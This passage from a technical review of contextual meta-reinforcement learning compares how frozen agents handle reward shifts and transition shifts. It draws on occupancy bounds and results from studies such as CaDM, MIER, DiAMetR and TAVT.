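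*Temporal Consistency Improves Generalization in Contextual Offline Meta Reinforcement Learning* provides better evidence that an encoder can neglect rewards in particular. It reports that an encoder trained only to support predictions failed to distinguish some tasks, most noticeably where only the rewards varied. The paper also compares two versions of UNICORN and finds a similar pattern. One version trains the encoder only to help predict rewards and next states, and the other adds a loss that separates tasks. On tasks within the training range, the prediction-only version scored 367 against the other's 668 on ant direction, where rewards vary. The gap was much smaller where transitions vary, with scores of 492 against 534 for the hopper's mass and 477 against 522 for the walker's friction.

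The balance of the loss between states and rewards may be responsible. The ant's next state has 29 numbers and its reward has one. If all the tasks share transitions, the latent can improve only the reward prediction, one of 30, so training may give it little weight. When the transitions vary, a latent that captures the difference can improve many predictions.

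## When changed transitions leave experience familiar

Premise 3 is that an agent's observations stay largely familiar when the transition function changes. A standard mathematical bound limits how unfamiliar they can become, but it is useful only for very small changes. In experiments, the premise seems to hold for some transition shifts but not others, and whether it holds is a poor guide to whether the agent copes.

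### How far a fixed policy's states can move

Suppose a policy is Markov, which means that it chooses actions from the current state alone. It runs in two environments that differ only in their transition functions, $P$ and $P'$. Its discounted state occupancy in the first is

$$d(s)=(1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\Pr(s_t=s),$$

the share of its time that it spends in state $s$, with early steps counting for more. If $P_\pi$ is the matrix of state-to-state probabilities under the policy, and $\rho$ the distribution of starting states, then $d=(1-\gamma)\rho+\gamma P_\pi d$. The occupancy $d'$ in the second environment satisfies the same equation with $P'_\pi$. Subtracting one from the other gives

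$$d'-d=\gamma\,(I-\gamma P'_\pi)^{-1}(P'_\pi-P_\pi)\,d.$$

The inverse equals $\sum_t\gamma^t(P'_\pi)^t$, which can magnify a difference by at most $1/(1-\gamma)$. Therefore

$$\mathrm{TV}(d,d')\;\le\;\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim d}\Big[\mathrm{TV}\big(P(\cdot|s,a),P'(\cdot|s,a)\big)\Big].$$

TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. *On Value Discrepancy of Imitation Learning* (2019) derives the bound in this way for two policies in one environment, and the same steps work for one policy in two environments. *Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback* (2020) proves a version for episodes of fixed length.

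The bound also limits the share of time the policy spends in new states. If the policy never entered a group of states in the first environment, its share of time there in the second is at most $\mathrm{TV}(d,d')$.

With $\gamma=0.9$, the bound's factor is 9, so the bound reaches 1 and becomes uninformative once transition probabilities change by 0.11 on average. With $\gamma=0.99$, a common choice for simulated robots, the factor is 99, and an average change of 0.01 makes the bound uninformative.

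The actual change in occupancy can be much smaller than the bound. In case B of the corridor, moves fail with probability 0.3 instead of 0.1. For a policy that walks to +4 and stays there in an endless episode, the bound on the change in occupancy is 0.67 for $\gamma=0.9$ and 0.86 for $\gamma=0.99$. The true changes are only 0.07 and 0.01, because the policy still visits the same cells.

For other changes the bound is nearly accurate. Suppose a robot never fell in training, but in the new environment it has a 1% chance of falling at each step and can't get up. With $\gamma=0.99$ the bound is 0.99, and the robot spends about half its discounted time on the floor, where it never was in training. A small change in transitions can lead to a lot of unfamiliar experience if its effects are irreversible.

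Total variation distance also ignores how close two states are. In a simulator without randomness, a slightly heavier robot ends each step in a slightly different state, and the distance between the two outcomes is already 1, the maximum. The bound is therefore uninformative for most of the robot experiments, although the robot's experience may look almost the same.

Bounds on returns have the same weakness. The simulation lemma limits how much one policy's return can differ between two similar MDPs. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) proves a version for rewards between 0 and 1 that multiplies the difference between the MDPs by $2\gamma/(1-\gamma)^2$. With $\gamma=0.99$ this factor is 19,800, while the return can't exceed 100. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (2024) derives a tight version, but even a tight bound must cover the worst pair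 of environments, such as one in which the robot falls.

A frozen meta-reinforcement-learning agent is not a Markov policy, because its action in a given state may depend on its context. The bound still applies if we treat the agent's memory as part of the state. The memory updates by a fixed rule, so the right-hand side stays the same, but the left-hand side now covers pairs of state and memory. An agent can be in a familiar state with a memory it never had in training. The sum also has to run over the whole task instead of one episode, because the memory carries over between episodes.

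Memory can also turn a small change in transitions into a large change in behaviour. A corridor agent might learn to turn round after three failed moves in a row, because in training this nearly always meant a wall. The probability that three given moves all fail rises from 0.001 in training to 0.027 in case B, so the agent turns round by mistake far more often, whereas a Markov policy would keep walking.

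### Adaptation and robustness

An agent can cope with new transitions through adaptation or robustness. An agent that adapts identifies the new dynamics from its context and adjusts its behaviour, while a robust agent may have learned one way of behaving that works under both the old and new dynamics. Only adaptation provides evidence about the context encoder.

Benad, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks for Contextual RL under Discontinuous Shifts*, give a definition that separates families of tasks along these lines. Call a policy blind if it receives only the current state. A family is non-overlapping if there is some $\epsilon>0$ such that every blind policy $\pi$ satisfies

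$$\max_{M}\big[\bar J_M(\pi^*_M)-\bar J_M(\pi)\big]\ge\epsilon,$$

where $\bar J_M$ is the return in task $M$ on a fixed scale and $\pi^*_M$ is the best policy for that task. In such a family, any single behaviour loses a noticeable amount somewhere. In an overlapping family, some blind policy comes as close as we like to the best return in every task, so a high score is no evidence of adaptation.

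The most direct test of whether an agent adapts is to interfere with its context:

1. Run the frozen agent on the test task with its own context and record the return.
2. Run it again on the same task, but give the policy a latent computed from another task's context.
3. Compare the two returns.

If the return is lower with the substitute context, the agent was using what it had learned about the dynamics, and if the return is unchanged, it was not. The substitute should come from a training task with the same reward function, so that it is wrong only about the dynamics. Removing the context is a cruder test, because a policy that always received one may break down without it, which would make the context seem more useful than it is.

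An easier control is to train a separate blind policy on the same tasks. This shows whether adapting helps on those tasks, but not whether a particular agent adapts. The studies below use either this control or no control.

### Changes of mass, damping and length

The clearest early results on gradual changes come from Lee, Seo and colleagues (2020), in *Context-aware Dynamics Model for Generalization in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*. Their method, CaDM, trains an encoder to turn the last 5 or 10 transitions into a latent vector of ten numbers. A forward model uses this vector to predict the next state, and a backward model uses it to predict the current state from the next one. Lee and colleagues added the backward model to keep the encoder from specialising too much in the forward dynamics of the training tasks.

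They gave the latent to a policy trained with PPO and compared it with two other PPO agents, one blind and one with a PEARL-style encoder trained on returns. All the weights stayed frozen in the test. Each task varied two physical parameters, and both lay outside the training range in the test:

| Task | What varies | Training | Moderate test | Extreme test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | Push force | 5 to 15 | 3 to 3.5, 16.5 to 17 | 2 to 2.5, 17.5 to 18 |
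| | Pole length | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.25 to 0.3, 0.7 to 0.75 | 0.15 to 0.2, 0.8 to 0.85 |
| Pendulum | Mass, length | 0.75 to 1.25 | 0.5 to 0.7, 1.3 to 1.5 | 0.2 to 0.4, 1.6 to 1.8 |
| Half-cheetah | Mass, damping | 0.75 to 1.25 | 0.4 to 0.5, 1.5 to 1.6 | 0.2 to 0.3, 1.7 to 1.8 |

The half-cheetah's figures are multiples of the normal values. The average returns over five training runs, for the training, moderate and extreme ranges in turn, were:

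| Task | Blind | PEARL-style encoder | CaDM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 200 → 199 → 188 | 200 → 198 → 188 | 200 → 198 → 193 |
| Pendulum | −945 → −1113 → −1357 | −451 → −645 → −1137 | −199 → −280 → −426 |
| Half-cheetah | 2043 → 808 → 574 | 1585 → 642 → 462 | 2652 → 1224 → 1021 |

On cart-pole, where the agent pushes a cart to keep a pole upright, every method worked. The blind policy scored nearly the maximum of 200 even in the extreme test, so the task hardly requires adaptation. A researcher who tested only the PEARL-style agent might have concluded that it had adapted to the new dynamics.

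The half-cheetah results contradict the claim that frozen agents cope with new transitions. The PEARL-style agent and the blind policy both lost about 60% of their return in the moderate test. The PEARL-style agent's encoder gave it no visible advantage in training or outside the training range. CaDM had higher returns throughout but still lost more than half. These averages are rough, since returns varied by hundreds of points between runs. There was also no oracle, so some of the loss may be unavoidable. For example, a heavier robot may not be able to run as fast.

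The context clearly mattered on the pendulum, which has to swing up and stay upright. The PEARL-style agent did much better than the blind one in the training range and kept most of this advantage in the moderate test. It lost most of the advantage in the extreme test, where CaDM's agent still scored far better than both.

Lee and colleagues also used the latent for planning. A planner that was given the reward function chose actions by simulating their consequences in the learned model. On the half-cheetah, an ensemble of models with CaDM's latent scored 8,264 in the training range and 7,087 in the moderate test, a loss of 14%. Without the latent, the same ensemble fell from 4,347 to 2,020. This is good evidence that a frozen encoder can represent masses and dampings absent from its training, but the result depended on the ensemble. With a single model, the latent raised returns in both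 ranges but also increased the proportion lost in the moderate test, from 34% to 56%.

A further experiment on cart-pole supports the idea that these models used their context. When Lee and colleagues widened the range of training tasks, only the model with the latent improved on unfamiliar tasks.

Fu, Tang and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Effective Context for Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, reached a less favourable conclusion about encoders that learn by predicting dynamics. Their method, CCM, separates the latents of different tasks with a contrastive loss:

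$$\mathcal{L}=-\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{\exp f(z,z_n)}{\sum_{j}\exp f(z,z_j)}\right].$$

Here $z$ and $z_n$ come from two batches of transitions from the same task $n$, the sum runs over all training tasks, and $f$ is a learned measure of similarity. Fu and colleagues combined this loss with either PEARL's value-based loss or CaDM's prediction loss, and compared the combinations with each loss on its own.

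In their transition shift, the half-cheetah's mass ranged from 0.2 to 1.5 in training and from 1.5 to 1.8 in the test. In a matching reward shift, target speeds ranged from 0 to 2.5 m/s in training and from 2.5 to 3 m/s in the test. The contrastive loss worked better with the prediction loss than with the value-based loss for masses within the training range, but the reverse was true in both out-of-distribution tests.

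Fu and colleagues think the prediction loss makes the encoder overfit to the dynamics of the training tasks. If so, premise 2 applies to transition shifts as well. But the evidence is thin. They ran each experiment three times and published the results only as learning curves. They included no blind policy, so it is unclear how much the agents needed their latents to run with a heavier body. The test range also extended only slightly beyond a wide training range.

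### When the controls reverse

Mass and damping change how strongly an action works. Other changes alter what the action does. Benad and colleagues built a set of tasks, the Actuator Inversion Benchmark, around the simplest example, in which a hidden sign $c$ multiplies every action:

$$P_c(s'|s,a)=P(s'|s,\,c\cdot a),\qquad c\in\{+1,-1\}.$$

When $c=-1$, a push to the right moves the robot left. Other tasks in the benchmark swap two control channels, so the command for the shoulder moves the wrist. For comparison, the benchmark includes overlapping families that vary only quantities such as gravity, friction or motor strength.

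A blind policy can't do well under both signs. Reversing the controls has the same effect as reversing the policy, so if $-\pi$ is the policy that always takes the opposite action to $\pi$, the average return over the two signs is

$$\tfrac12\big[J_{+1}(\pi)+J_{+1}(-\pi)\big].$$

Whenever $\pi$ moves towards the goal, $-\pi$ moves away from it. In a task where a point mass has to reach a goal, the blind policy scored 17 out of 100 on its training tasks when the sign could flip and 72 when friction varied instead.

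Both signs occur in training, so the reversal is in distribution. A second parameter, such as the mass of the point, is outside the training range. The mass runs from 0.5 to 1.5 in training and takes values from 0.1 to 0.5 or from 1.5 to 2 in the test. These experiments therefore test whether an agent can still recognise reversed controls on an unfamiliar body. They don't show what happens when an agent meets reversed controls for the first time, as in the corridor's case C and the reversed-joint test of Mendonca and colleagues.

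Benad and colleagues' own agent has a recurrent encoder that learns only by predicting the next state. The encoder's latent goes to a hypernetwork, a network that outputs weights for other networks, in this case a small group of weights shared by the policy, the critic and the dynamics model. These weights change from task to task, but the hypernetwork stays frozen, so the agent is still black-box in the sense used here.

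The table's scores are scaled so that 0 and 1 correspond to fixed reference returns for each environment. Each cell shows the score on the training tasks, then the score outside the training range. Benad and colleagues replaced the transformer in AMAGO-2, a successor to AMAGO, with a recurrent network. Their version of PEARL trains its encoder to help predict next states.

| Agent | Overlapping tasks | Non-overlapping tasks |
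|---|---|---|
| Blind policy | 0.79 → 0.55 | 0.44 → 0.37 |
| Policy given the true parameters | 0.79 → 0.56 | 0.79 → 0.64 |
| Hypernetwork given the true parameters | 0.83 → 0.58 | 0.80 → 0.69 |
| AMAGO-2 | 0.81 → 0.56 | 0.78 → 0.63 |
| Prediction-trained encoder | 0.79 → 0.55 | 0.78 → 0.61 |
| PEARL, prediction-trained | 0.83 → 0.60 | 0.78 → 0.65 |
| Shared hypernetwork | 0.84 → 0.59 | 0.84 → 0.73 |

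On the overlapping tasks, the blind policy, the agents with a context and the agents given the true parameters all did about equally well outside the training range. Every agent lost between a quarter and a third of its score. Errors in identifying the task can't explain this loss, since the agents given the true parameters lost just as much. Without an oracle, we can't tell whether the policies responded badly to values outside the training range or the new tasks were harder.

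The non-overlapping tasks give much better evidence of adaptation. Outside the training range, all the frozen agents with a context scored at least 0.61, compared with 0.37 for the blind policy. Some of this difference is expected, because Benad and colleagues classified the tasks partly by how badly blind policies did on them. But the frozen agents could not have scored so highly without detecting from their context what their actions did.

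### Why a sign flip is hard for a smooth latent

Suppose a latent represents a robot's mass, and the best force is proportional to that mass. If the encoder's estimate is 10% too low, the force is 10% too weak, and the robot can correct for this at the next step. A latent halfway between the latents for two training masses represents a mass between them, so networks trained on gradual changes can interpolate.

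Suppose the latent represents the sign of the controls, with +1 for normal, −1 for reversed, and no task in between. If the policy's output changes smoothly with the latent, it will be close to zero when the latent is close to zero, and the robot will barely move. If the estimate is slightly on the wrong side of zero, the robot moves the wrong way. A Gaussian prior makes estimates near zero more likely, because it draws the latent towards zero and spreads probability over values that match neither sign.

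The way a policy uses its latent may add to the difficulty. Most agents place the latent beside the state as an extra input to a network whose output is piecewise linear. Handling a flip means multiplying the state $s$ by the latent $z$, and the product has

$$\frac{\partial^2(sz)}{\partial s\,\partial z}=1$$

everywhere, whereas this derivative is zero almost everywhere for a piecewise linear function. Such a network can only approximate the product, using many small pieces. A hypernetwork can represent it exactly, because the latent sets weights that then multiply the state. The argument does not apply to transformers, as Benad and colleagues point out, because attention already involves multiplication.

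The two agents that received the true parameters provide some support for this. Outside the training range, the one with a hypernetwork scored 0.69 and the other scored 0.64. Neither agent had to infer anything, so the difference must come from the policy and critic.

The evidence against Gaussian latents is weaker. Benad and colleagues report that VariBAD did about as well as other agents when friction varied but struggled when the controls could reverse. But their version of PEARL, which also has a Gaussian prior, scored 0.65 on the non-overlapping tasks, while a similar encoder without one scored 0.61. VariBAD also had no trouble when the half-cheetah had to discover whether to run forwards or backwards, which is also a choice between two opposites. The point-mass task gives a reward only at the goal, so VariBAD may have struggled to learn it for reasons other than its Gaussian latents.

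Measurements of the latents suggest that agents treat the sign of their controls differently from mass or length. On tasks outside the training range, Benad and colleagues estimated how much information their agent's latent carried about the sign, which is at most $\ln 2\approx0.69$ nats. Early in training, the estimate came close to this maximum in two of three environments and reached a lower but still substantial level in the third. Information about the mass or length built up more slowly. Overall, the shared-hypernetwork agent's latents carried less information about the task than those of the prediction-trained agents, although its returns were higher. An agent may thus adapt to the sign of its controls while relying partly on robustness to handle its mass.

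A sign flip can also come from a parameter that varies continuously, without a hidden switch. In another of the benchmark's tasks, the agent has to keep a number $x$ near zero, and its action $a$ changes $x$ at the rate $c_1a+c_2a^2$. As $c_1$ passes smoothly from positive to negative, the agent has to start pushing in the opposite direction.

### Which transition shifts fit premise 3

The premise is most plausible when the agent's old behaviour still takes it through the same states, only more slowly or less reliably. More frequent failed moves have this effect, and a heavier body probably does too. A half-cheetah that can no longer reach its usual speed still moves at speeds it passed through in training while accelerating. A lighter body or weaker damping may instead carry the robot to speeds it never reached in training. Tests that average over heavier and lighter bodies, such as those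 of Lee and colleagues, may therefore mix shifts that fit the premise with shifts that don't.

Any change that makes the robot fall or get stuck contradicts the premise that experience stays familiar, even if its effect on each step is tiny. Reversed or swapped controls also contradict it, unless the agent trained with both arrangements. In that case, the agent has seen the reversed response before and can use it to identify the task.

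These are inferences from how the tasks work, since the three studies measured returns, prediction errors and latents, not how often the agents visited unfamiliar states. The pendulum is the most informative case because there is little doubt that the agent had seen its states before. Whatever its mass, the pendulum passed through every angle in training. The PEARL-style agent still lost most of its advantage over the blind policy in the extreme test. The same torque moves a heavier or longer pendulum less, so the agent had to time its swings differently, and familiarity with the angles was not enough to get the timing right.

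## Experiments that change rewards and transitions for the same agents

If frozen agents cope better with new transitions than with new rewards, the difference should appear in three studies that test the same methods on out-of-distribution tasks of both kinds. In all three, "the same agent" means the same algorithm trained separately on each family of tasks, so no single trained network faces both kinds of shift. Each study also introduces its own method, with the frozen agents as baselines to beat.

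### New targets and reversed joints

Mendonca and colleagues call their method MIER, short for "model identification and experience relabeling". It learns a model $\hat p(s',r\,|\,s,a;\theta,\phi)$ of next states and rewards, in which all tasks share the weights $\theta$ and the short vector $\phi$ describes the current task. In a new task, MIER works as follows:

1. It collects one or two episodes of experience.
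2. It adjusts $\phi$ by gradient descent, so that the model predicts this experience better:

$$\phi\leftarrow\phi-\alpha\nabla_\phi\,\mathbb{E}\big[-\log\hat p(s',r\,|\,s,a;\theta,\phi)\big].$$

3. It gives the adjusted $\phi$ to the policy as an extra input.
4. It takes transitions stored during meta-training, replaces their outcomes with the model's predictions for the new task, and trains the policy further on the result. This is the relabeling.

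Mendonca and colleagues also tested MIER-wR, a version without step 4 that combines a frozen policy with a task vector found by gradient descent. PEARL was the only black-box agent they tested on both kinds of shift, though they also ran MAML on both. MQL, another method with an encoder, appears only in the speed tests, with scores from an earlier paper. GrBAL, which adapts a dynamics model and plans with it, appears only in the joint tests because it needs the reward function in advance.

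The reward shifts were the half-cheetah's higher target speeds and the ant's missing quarter of directions. The transition shifts were the half-cheetah's reversed joints and a similar set of tasks for the ant, in which each training task reversed four of the first seven joints and each test task reversed the eighth and three others. Averaged over three training runs, PEARL compared with MIER like this:

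| Test | What changes | PEARL's result |
|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah speed | Rewards | Behind MIER and MIER-wR |
| Ant direction | Rewards | Far behind MIER, and behind MIER-wR |
| Half-cheetah joints | Transitions | Far behind both |
| Ant joints | Transitions | Level with MIER-wR, behind MIER |

With the ant, PEARL trailed MIER-wR when the rewards changed (new directions) but matched it when the transitions changed (reversed joints), which fits the claim. With the half-cheetah, PEARL trailed under both kinds of change, so those results do not support it. Matching MIER-wR on the ant also does not show that PEARL coped with reversed joints, since both agents may have done badly.

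The comparison with MIER is also uneven. In the reward tests, MIER learned only a reward model and kept the stored next states, but in the joint tests it also had to predict next states. PEARL's smaller deficit on the ant's joints could therefore mean that MIER-wR did worse there rather than that PEARL did better.

The two joint tests may also have differed in difficulty. On either robot, a policy suited to the most similar training task would have the wrong sign for two joints, which is a third of the half-cheetah's controls but only a quarter of the ant's. Every method had 2.5 million training samples for the ant joint test and 1.5 million for every other test. Either difference could explain why PEARL looked better on the ant.

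Both reward tests also used more training tasks than the joint tests. They used 100 each, while the half-cheetah joint test used only ten. For the ant joint test, Mendonca and colleagues describe 35 training combinations in the main text but list ten in the appendix. An encoder trained on only ten tasks could memorise them without learning what each joint contributes.

The joint tests provide some evidence about whether the policy or the task estimate was at fault. The gradient steps in these tests changed only $\phi$ in the model, yet relabeling improved the policy on both robots. The adjusted $\phi$ must therefore have carried enough information about the reversed joints for the model to make useful predictions, and the frozen policy had failed to use all of it. Some of the improvement may have come from the real experience that MIER mixed into the relabeled data, although this was only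 about 5%. The policy half of premise 2 thus seems to apply to a transition shift.

The speed tests are harder to interpret. In the more difficult version, the stored transitions came from tasks with targets of at most 1.5 m/s, so relabeling gave the policy new rewards for mostly slow running. MIER still beat every other method, including MQL, which had matched it in the easier version. But MIER, like TrMRL in Melo's test, could have done this just by running near the top of its training range.

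### Distant goals and stronger wind

DiAMetR, the method of Ajay and colleagues, trains several policies on increasingly broad sets of imagined tasks. One policy is not enough because, in their model of goal search, a policy prepared for a large shift takes longer to find the goal when the shift is small. In the earlier example, ten common goals account for 99% of training tasks and 90 rare goals for the rest. The best exploration policy for that mixture finds the goal in about 17 episodes on average. If half the test tasks have rare goals, it needs about 200, while a policy prepared for the new mixture needs 80. But this second policy would need 41 episodes on the original mixture.

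DiAMetR trains one policy for each of nine shift sizes $\epsilon$. For each, it looks for

$$\max_\pi\;\min_{q}\;\mathbb{E}_{M\sim q}\big[\text{return of }\pi\text{ in }M\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{train}}\,\|\,q)\le\epsilon.$$

An adversary chooses the task distribution $q$ to make the policy do badly, but $q$ must stay within a limited distance of the training distribution. When the test tasks lie outside the training range, $q$ is a distribution over latents, and a decoder turns each latent into an imagined reward function or transition function. At test time, the agent has 250 trials to find out which policy earns the most reward. It chooses between policies by Thompson sampling, a form of posterior sampling.

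Every policy in the family is a version of RL² whose weights stay frozen, so DiAMetR's success is evidence against the idea that frozen weights are themselves the problem. But DiAMetR is also helped by built-in assumptions about the tasks that ordinary agents lack. Its reward decoder assumes that each task rewards a single place, and its transition decoder assumes that tasks differ only by a constant added to the next state, which is how the wind in these experiments works.

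The tests extended the training range outwards in several steps:

| Environment | What varies | Training range | Furthest test range | Episodes per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | Distance to hidden goal | 0–0.5 | 0.65–0.7 | 2 |
| Robot gripper | Distance to hidden object | 0–0.1 | 0.18–0.2 | 2 |
| Block pushing | Distance to hidden target | 0–0.5 | 0.9–1.0 | 2 |
| Wind | Wind speed | 0–0.05 | 0.08–0.09 | 1 |

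The first three environments change only the rewards. In the ant environment, RL², VariBAD and HyperX fell further behind DiAMetR as the goals moved outwards, and the same happened with the gripper and the block. DiAMetR's performance also declined, but more slowly. Two simpler robots gave similar results. Ajay and colleagues also tried a version of the ant task that gave a reward at every step based on the distance to the goal. DiAMetR's lead was smaller in that version, which suggests that the baselines' trouble lay partly in finding a sparse reward. However, its training distribution included some distant goals, so it tested tasks that were rare in training, not new ones.

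Wind navigation is the only one of the four environments in which the transitions shift. A robot moving on a two-dimensional plane must reach a goal that is in the same place in every task, while a constant wind pushes it in an unknown direction. Ajay and colleagues summarise the four environments together and report, with no exception for wind, that DiAMetR matched or beat the three baselines and that its lead grew with the size of the shift. On this account, stronger winds hurt the frozen baselines just as more distant goals did, so the asymmetry between reward and transition shifts does not appear.

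But the wind test is a poor match for the others because its goal stays fixed, so the agent never has to search for it as agents in the other tests do. Even if the baselines had lost less in the wind, this difference would be enough to explain it. The wind agent also observes its own position. If the wind moves the robot by its full speed at every step, the strongest test wind would carry it 2.25 units in a 25-step episode, more than twice the distance from the origin to the goal. A robot that kept steering towards the goal would correct for much of this drift without estimating the wind.

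Ajay and colleagues' comparison includes neither a blind policy, which would show how much such steering can achieve, nor an oracle trained on the stronger winds, which would show whether the robot could overcome them at all. They suggest future work on more complex tasks with differing transitions, so they do not seem to consider the wind test conclusive either.

### Speeds, goals and body masses

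Kim, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Aware Virtual Training*, cover the widest range of baselines. Their method, TAVT, adds virtual tasks to PEARL by blending the latents of training tasks, as LDM does. The main differences are that TAVT's decoder imagines next states as well as rewards, and that its encoder has to place tasks at meaningful distances from each other. The distance between tasks $i$ and $j$ is

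$$d(i,j)=\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\Big[\big|R_i(s,a)-R_j(s,a)\big|+\eta\,W_2\big(P_i(\cdot|s,a),P_j(\cdot|s,a)\big)\Big],$$

where $D$ is the stored experience. The Wasserstein distance $W_2$ measures how far one distribution has to move to become the other. A loss makes the distance between two latents match $d$. Another requires the encoder, when it reads virtual experience, to recover the latent that produced it. A further network learns to distinguish virtual experience from real experience, and the decoder learns to fool it. At test time all these weights stay frozen.

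Imagined transitions caused more trouble than imagined rewards. Kim and colleagues found that errors in the predicted next states made the critic overestimate returns, while errors in predicted rewards had little effect. For tasks with varying masses they therefore used only a small part of each prediction,

$$\hat s'_{\text{reg}}=0.1\,\hat s'+0.9\,s',$$

where $s'$ is the next state from real training experience. In training on imagined tasks, then, new dynamics were the harder case.

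#### Comparison with oracles

Four of the six MuJoCo settings change only the reward. Three of these repeat Lee and Chung's tests of half-cheetah speed, ant goals and four ant directions. In the fourth setting, the ant trains on two directions, 0 and 90 degrees, and is tested on 45, 135 and 315 degrees. The 45-degree direction requires interpolation, and the other two require extrapolation.

The remaining settings vary the body mass of the hopper and the walker. Training multiplies the normal mass by a factor of up to 0.5 or between 3 and 3.5, and testing uses factors from 0.75 to 2.75. According to the appendix, both robots keep their original reward functions and only the masses change, so these tests are transition shifts in the sense used here. Kim and colleagues state in the main text, however, that both rewards and transitions vary in these settings.

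TAVT outscored the baselines on the out-of-distribution tasks, both with new rewards and with new masses. It came close to its oracle in two of the four reward settings (half-cheetah speed and ant goals) and one of the two mass settings (the walker's). This rough count shows no difference between reward shifts and transition shifts for TAVT.

VariBAD is the only baseline with its own oracle. The oracle did well in most settings, but ordinary VariBAD did clearly worse than TAVT when the test tasks were new. For the other seven baselines, the only oracle to compare against is another method's, so any gap reflects both the shift and ordinary differences between algorithms.

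Such a gap can be misleading. Kim and colleagues' plots of PEARL's paths in the ant-goal setting show that it reached neither the training goals nor the new ones, so its low score on new goals is weak evidence about the effect of the shift.

LDM shows the reverse of the claimed asymmetry. It beat the other agents on new rewards in Lee and Chung's tests, but Kim and colleagues report that it failed to adapt to new masses. They attribute this failure to its virtual tasks, which vary only the rewards. LDM's weights are frozen at test time like those of the other black-box agents, so whether reward or transition shifts do more harm can depend on the tasks an agent was trained on.

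It is less clear whether TAVT itself needed to know the walker's mass to succeed. Its virtual next states were nine-tenths real, which is consistent with learning a way of walking that suits many masses. But its returns fell substantially when Kim and colleagues removed the virtual tasks, so training on them helped.

#### New goals for a robot arm

Kim and colleagues also tested two Meta-World tasks in which a robot arm has to reach a point or push an object to it. Only the goal varies. In the original version, training and test goals come from the same box. For the altered versions, they divided the box into 125 blocks and separated the central 27 from the rest. Agents trained on the outer blocks and tested on the central ones must interpolate, and agents trained on the central blocks and tested on the outer ones must extrapolate. The success rates, averaged over five training runs, were:

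| Agent | Reach: original → interpolating → extrapolating | Push: original → interpolating → extrapolating |
|---|---|---|
| MAML | 0.97 → 0.56 → 0.48 | 0.94 → 0.78 → 0.55 |
| RL² | 0.95 → 0.86 → 0.73 | 0.98 → 0.79 → 0.38 |
| VariBAD | 0.73 → 0.82 → 0.82 | 0.88 → 0.83 → 0.65 |
| LDM | 0.76 → 0.87 → 0.79 | 0.83 → 0.77 → 0.72 |
| PEARL | 0.48 → 0.52 → 0.48 | 0.61 → 0.79 → 0.55 |
| CCM | 0.65 → 0.78 → 0.81 | 0.18 → 0.12 → 0.15 |
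| AMAGO | 0.71 → 0.93 → 0.43 | 0.87 → 0.98 → 0.83 |
| MIER | 0.61 → 0.62 → 0.65 | 0.59 → 0.45 → 0.61 |
| TAVT | 0.98 → 0.96 → 0.99 | 0.98 → 0.98 → 0.92 |

RL²'s results on Push fit the claim about rewards, with a moderate loss when it interpolates and a severe one when it extrapolates. VariBAD does not decline on Reach. Its apparent improvement may be due to chance, since its scores varied by about 0.11 or 0.12 between runs. Easier training may also have contributed, because each of the three versions required separate training and an agent that trains on the central blocks has to learn only about a fifth of the box.

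How an agent adapts doesn't predict how much performance it loses. MAML takes gradient steps in the new task, but it lost more than RL², whose weights stay fixed, on Reach and less on Push. MIER's scores hardly changed on Reach, but they were mediocre to begin with.

The extrapolated goals are also surprisingly close to the training goals. The box for Reach measures 20 by 10 by 25 cm if its coordinates are in metres, and the test goals are the centres of the outer blocks. The furthest of them is

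$$\sqrt{2^2+1^2+2.5^2}\approx3.4\text{ cm}$$

outside the training region. For Push, where the box is only 1 cm high, the furthest is about 2.2 cm outside. Meta-World usually counts an attempt as successful if it ends within about 5 cm of the goal. By that standard, an agent that always aimed for the nearest point in its training region would succeed every time.

RL² succeeded in only 38% of its attempts on Push, so it must often have done worse than if it had treated the new task as the nearest known one. Unfamiliar states are an unlikely cause, because the new goals required almost no new positions of the arm or the object. A misreading of the rewards, or a policy that responds badly to a slightly unusual memory, would better explain the failures. This supports premise 2 and counts against premise 1. But neither task has a version with altered transitions, so the result is not evidence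 about the asymmetry between reward and transition shifts.

#### Plots of the latents

Kim and colleagues compared the latents of five agents in the ant-goal setting. PEARL's latents hardly separated the goals. CCM, VariBAD and LDM separated the training goals but scattered the new goals or arranged them in an order that did not match the goals' directions. TAVT's latents for new goals fell between those of the inner and outer training goals, at the correct angles.

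TAVT's latents were equally orderly in the other settings. They lined up by target speed for the half-cheetah and by mass for the walker, and they reproduced the three-dimensional arrangement of the goals for the robot arm. A single frozen encoder design can thus represent new rewards and new transitions about equally well, at least when the new tasks lie in a gap between training tasks.

For the baselines, the plots suggest that the encoder fails under a reward shift, but there are no matching plots for new masses. The evidence on goals is also weaker than it looks. Most of the plots use t-SNE, which reduces many dimensions to two while keeping similar points together. Kim and colleagues use another technique in one comparison because t-SNE tends to produce clusters, so the scattered goals may be partly an artefact. The robot-arm plots also come from agents trained on 500 goals to make the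 plots stable, whereas the success rates come from agents trained on 50.

### What a fair comparison requires

In each study, the reward tests and the transition tests differ in more than the kind of shift:

| Study | Reward shifts | Transition shifts | What else differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mendonca and colleagues | Faster speeds, missing directions | New combinations of reversed joints | Number of training tasks, what MIER has to predict |
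| Ajay and colleagues | More distant hidden goals | Stronger wind, fixed goal | Need to search, number of episodes |
| Kim and colleagues | Gaps in speeds, goals and directions, and directions beyond the range | Gaps in body mass | Robot, version of the simulator |

The sizes of reward shifts and transition shifts have no common unit. Kim and colleagues use the same numbers for half-cheetah speeds and walker masses, with training values below 0.5 and above 3 and test values in between, but a gap of 2.5 m/s is not equal to a gap of 2.5 body weights. TAVT's distance $d$ adds differences in rewards to differences in transitions, but their relative weight depends on a constant $\eta$ that Kim and colleagues set by hand. At their MuJoCo value of 0.1, a difference of 10 in the next state counts as much as a difference of 1 in the reward.

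The distance also depends on where the stored experience comes from. A half-cheetah running at 1.75 m/s misses targets of 0.5 and 3 m/s by the same amount, so both reward functions give it the same reward. Xiong and colleagues found that smaller shifts usually allowed faster gradient adaptation, and they too concluded that the field needs an accurate way to measure a shift's size.

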